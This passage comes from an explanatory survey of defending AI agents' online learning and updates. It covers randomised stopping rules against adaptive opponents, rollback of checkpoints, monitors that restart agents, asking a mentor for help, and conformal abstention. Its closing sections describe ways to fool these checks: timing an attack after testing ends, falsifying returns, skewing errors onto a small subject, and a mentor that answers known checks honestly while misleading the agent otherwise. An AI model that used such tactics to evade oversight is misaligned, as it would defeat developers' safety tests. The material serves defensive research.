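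If the player stops practicing as soon as the results are convincing enough, an opponent who knows this rule can calculate when the player will stop and remove the weakness just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that no stopping rule based only on the results can be both safe and useful. The stopping time has to depend on a random number that the opponent can't see. Deciding at random whether to select the strategy after stopping doesn't help, because the opponent still knows when practice ends.

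The player must also spread the chance of stopping thinly. An opponent can pick a moment in advance to remove the weakness, so to keep the risk of a wrong selection below 5%, the player must have at most a 5% chance of selecting at any particular moment. To be 95% likely to select a good strategy eventually, the player therefore needs at least 19 possible stopping points. Lyu and Xu call their method SPAR, and it works like this:

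1. The player secretly draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. After each game, the player updates a measure of the evidence that the strategy is above the target. With a target of 60% and an alternative of 70%, a win multiplies the evidence by 0.7/0.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.3/0.4.
3. The evidence has a cap. Whenever a win would push it above the cap, the player adds the excess to a running total.
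4. The player selects the strategy once the total reaches the secret number.

No single game can add more than the permitted error rate to the total. Once the opponent has removed the weakness, wins become rarer and the evidence tends to fall, so the total's expected growth over all later games combined is at most the permitted error rate. Because the secret number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the total reaches it after the weakness is gone is also at most the permitted error rate.

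This protection requires many more games. Reducing the permitted error from 5% to 1% takes roughly one and a half times as many practice games against an opponent that never changes, but about five times as many against an adaptive one. Suppose the target is 60%, the strategy starts at 65% and the permitted error is 5%. Lyu and Xu's results imply that if the player sees only wins and losses, no method can reliably succeed unless it has at least 120 games and the advantage is sure to last that long. The proof for SPAR requires a budget of 102,400 games, which is known to be enough but may be far more than necessary.

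In one simulation, the good strategy's chance of winning fell from 65% to 62% after its 100th win and to 50% after its 100,000th. SPAR selected the strategy while its win rate was still above the 60% target in 97.1% of runs, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary sequential test. Part of the difference arose because the ordinary test measured evidence for a 65% win rate. That evidence tended to shrink once the rate fell to 62%, even though the strategy still met the target.

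Replays of rock-paper-scissors matches were less encouraging. They used a program that learns whether a player tends to repeat moves or switch in a particular direction. With 80 practice rounds and a target of 55%, the method correctly selected a strategy in 8.81% of replays, compared with 4.76% for the ordinary test. With 200 rounds, its success rate fell to 1.55%, because the longer trial gave the program more time to learn the strategy and so reduced the advantage being tested.

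The guarantee assumes that an opponent who has removed a weakness doesn't bring it back while the player keeps using the same strategy. It also covers only the next game, whereas a released checkpoint may face thousands of users. A company that releases updates on a regular schedule, as Cursor does after its tests, could make the end of each test harder to predict but would still have to watch for attacks that begin after the release.

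### Rejecting data and restoring checkpoints

Developers can also try to keep bad data out of an update. In 2008, researchers proposed Reject On Negative Impact, a defence for spam filters. It measures how training on each email would affect the filter's performance, and leaves out any email that would make the filter much worse. This stopped some attacks but not all.

The same idea could apply to feedback from users. Cursor could train Tab with and without one account's responses, then compare the two versions on trusted examples that neither had trained on. But testing accounts one by one would take a lot of computing, and one account's effect may be too small to measure even when 50 accounts together do serious damage. Repeated testing would also exclude some honest users, about 50 of every 1,000 if the test wrongly rejects 5% of harmless accounts.

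The trusted examples must also include whatever the attacker is targeting. If a rare programming language makes up 1% of them, a drop of 50 percentage points in the score for that language lowers the overall score by only half a point. Scoring each language separately would make the damage easier to see, though small groups need more data for their scores to be reliable.

Developers can undo a bad update by restoring an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Thomas and colleagues build a similar option into their agent. It keeps a list of every policy that has passed the test, including the original, and uses the one with the highest predicted performance.

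Restoring a checkpoint recovers the old weights but doesn't undo harm outside the agent, such as a leaked password or a lost customer. It may also leave false notes in the agent's memory and poisoned examples in its training data. If developers don't remove those examples, the next round of training may teach the agent the same harmful behaviour again. If the damage built up slowly, the most recent checkpoints will contain some of it, so developers need to keep older ones too.

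Developers need time to notice that a checkpoint needs replacing. If an update lowers the average return from 100 to 96 and the standard deviation stays the same, they need roughly 271 episodes before the drop is clear at 95% confidence. By then, the agent has lost about 1,080 points. Developers could react sooner by accepting more false alarms, but an adversary could then play unusually well after a good update to make them undo it. The restored checkpoint may also have the weakness that the update was meant to fix.

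### When an accurate alarm doesn't help

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that an accurate monitor can still lead to bad decisions. They consider a monitor that watches an AI agent at work and restarts the task when it predicts failure. For one restart from the original state, with no delay or cost for monitoring:

change in success rate = (1 − q) × τ × p − q × φ × (1 − p)

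q is the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and p is the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed in the remaining time. The monitor raises an alarm for a share τ of the attempts that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that a restart ruins.

The same monitor can raise or lower an agent's success rate, depending on how often restarts succeed. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and the monitor is right 90% of the time, with τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1. If restarts never succeed, using the monitor lowers the success rate by five percentage points. If they succeed 10% of the time, it makes no difference, and if they succeed 80% of the time, it raises the success rate by 35 points.

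The formula also applies if an alarm makes the agent switch to an older policy, provided the older policy starts the task from the beginning. If the current policy succeeds in 99% of tasks and the older one in 90%, the same monitor would slightly reduce the success rate, because most of its alarms would interrupt tasks that were going well. If an attack defeats both policies, the task would fail even with a perfect alarm, though stopping early might limit the damage.

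Jain and Vedam also examined 194 attempts by coding agents at 19 software problems. Without training a monitor, they estimated what would happen if an agent restarted whenever it had not finished after 16 of its 30 permitted calls to the language model. On the first seven problems, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.29 points, and the whole gain came from one failed attempt on one problem. The rule lowered success by 42.29 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often solved problems after the 16th call. Across all 19 problems, it slightly lowered Luna's success rate too.

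The researchers then checked whether restarting or continuing was better for particular problems at particular times. None of the 103 comparisons established that either was better. The researchers had only five attempts per problem for each model, so this is weak evidence that the choice makes no difference. The result shows that developers should test the intervention as well as the alarm, and may need many more attempts to do so.

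### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Most learning algorithms try different actions to see which work. This is unacceptable if an action could cause permanent harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crash.

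In their model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming none has happened yet. The agent's aim is to maximise the product of these payoffs:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = payoff at step 1 × payoff at step 2 × … × payoff at step T

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has an average payoff of 0.999, which looks almost perfect, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Raising that chance to 99% would require a payoff of 0.99999 at each step. Low average regret is therefore not enough. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and they want this difference to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

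The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent can apply this advice to similar situations, and the model assumes that the harm from doing so is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

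Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent must in general keep asking for help at a steady rate or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In their proof, every situation is a number between 0 and 1, and they divide this range into many small sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. A wrong action adds only a small risk of catastrophe because the sections are small, but these risks add up.

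For instance, with a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks a question in at least 90% of the sections. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, so it makes roughly 450,000 mistakes. If the harm grows by one unit of probability per unit of distance, each mistake carries an average risk of 0.000025. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

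The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent can learn. The agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and one of two conditions must hold. Either the set is simple enough to learn even when an adversary picks every situation, or it meets a weaker standard of simplicity and the adversary can choose only spread-out distributions of situations. Blanchard and Kpotufe put a similar restriction on adversaries in classification. The agent then does the following at each step:

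1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and uses the weights to choose a policy, which proposes an action.
2. If the current situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor took that action, it asks the mentor and follows the advice.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each departure. Total regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help approach zero as the number of steps grows.

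The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe, which a surgeon could do by never operating. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also earn reward. The paper gives the example of a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can't find out which is which without risking permanently low reward, but it can find out by asking a mentor one question.

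The extension compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent takes the bad path and the mentor would have taken the good one, all the reward lost afterwards counts as regret. Under conditions similar to the earlier ones, the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help both approach zero, without anyone resetting the agent.

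However, they may approach it extremely slowly. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on how often the agent asks for help shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, after a million steps this allows the agent to ask on 3% of steps when n = 1, 53% when n = 10 and 93% when n = 100. With n = 10, the bound would take 10^44 steps to fall to 1%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions.

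An adversary could exploit the agent's caution by presenting one unfamiliar situation after another. The bound on the number of questions grows with the range of situations the agent meets, so a browsing agent that asked about every strange web page could overwhelm its mentor, who might start approving requests without reading them.

### Learning when not to answer

When no mentor is available, an agent can sometimes decline to act. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that teaches a language model when to answer "I don't know". The model gives an answer only if the answer's confidence score reaches a threshold. ExAUL uses a variant of EXP3 to choose among 1,000 thresholds, based on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. It aims to keep the error rate among the answers the model gives below a target.

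One vote gives information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same answer and the same vote. If it abstains, every threshold above its confidence would also have led it to abstain. With 1,000 thresholds, using this shared information removes a factor of about 32 from the growth of the regret bound.

Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how far the share of all questions answered wrongly can exceed the target. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, and it holds even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the model's earlier responses. With 30,000 questions, the bound is still about 7.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is larger than a target error rate of 5%.

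The method did better than this in tests with GPT-5.4. In one, a language model asked questions designed to push ExAUL's error rate above the 20% target across 15,000 questions. The first questions were all difficult, which made ExAUL abstain more often. Later ones mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which its confidence was low. The error rate stayed below 20%. In a simulated conversation with a target of 10%, the error rate fell to about 11%, compared with about 19% when GPT-5.4 always answered.

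The first tactic failed to raise the error rate, but it made the model less useful. An attacker who wanted the model to stop helping honest users could count that as a success. A model that always abstains meets the error target, so developers also have to track how often it answers.

The guarantee covers the error rate across all the questions together, so the rate for some groups of questions can be much higher than the average. When Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of questions with an overall target of 10%, the error rate was about 16–21% on the harder set and 5–7% on the easier one. An attacker could concentrate on a small subject, or ask many easy questions on other subjects so that more errors on the small one still fit within the overall target.

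### If the mentor or the test is compromised

ExAUL protects against difficult questions more than against dishonest votes, because it uses votes to measure its errors. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers and 250 are wrong, but attackers give 150 of the wrong ones a thumbs-up. The measured error rate would be 10%, which meets a 10% target even though the true rate is 25%.

A compromised mentor causes a similar problem. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, who doesn't have to be perfect, so an agent can copy harmful advice and still have zero regret. The harm can also outlast the attack, because once the agent has recorded the bad advice, it treats similar situations as familiar and becomes less likely to ask about them again, even after an honest mentor returns.

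False results can also make a worse policy pass a statistical test. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the new policy really earns an average of 98, compared with 100 for the old policy. An attacker adds 120 points to the recorded returns of 20 of the 400 episodes. The recorded average rises to 104 and the lower bound is just above 100, so the update passes. More data doesn't help if the attacker can still falsify 5% of it. The average stays at 104 while the margin of error shrinks, so the wrong decision looks more certain.

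Developers can allow for this if they can limit how much an attacker could change. If returns lie between 0 and 200 and an attacker can alter at most 5% of them, the average can move by at most 10 points. Requiring a lower bound of 110 instead of 100 would block the false improvement, but would also block a real improvement to 104. Reducing the attacker's share of the data is usually better, for instance by using test episodes that developers run themselves. In small games, an exact certificate avoids the problem because it relies on the rules of the game and not on reported results.

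Developers can check a mentor by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. If a compromised mentor gives bad advice on 5% of questions at random, 20 such checks have a 64% chance of catching at least one bad answer, and 59 checks have a 95% chance. But a mentor who recognises the checks can answer them honestly and mislead the agent the rest of the time, so the checks have to look like ordinary questions and arrive at unpredictable times.
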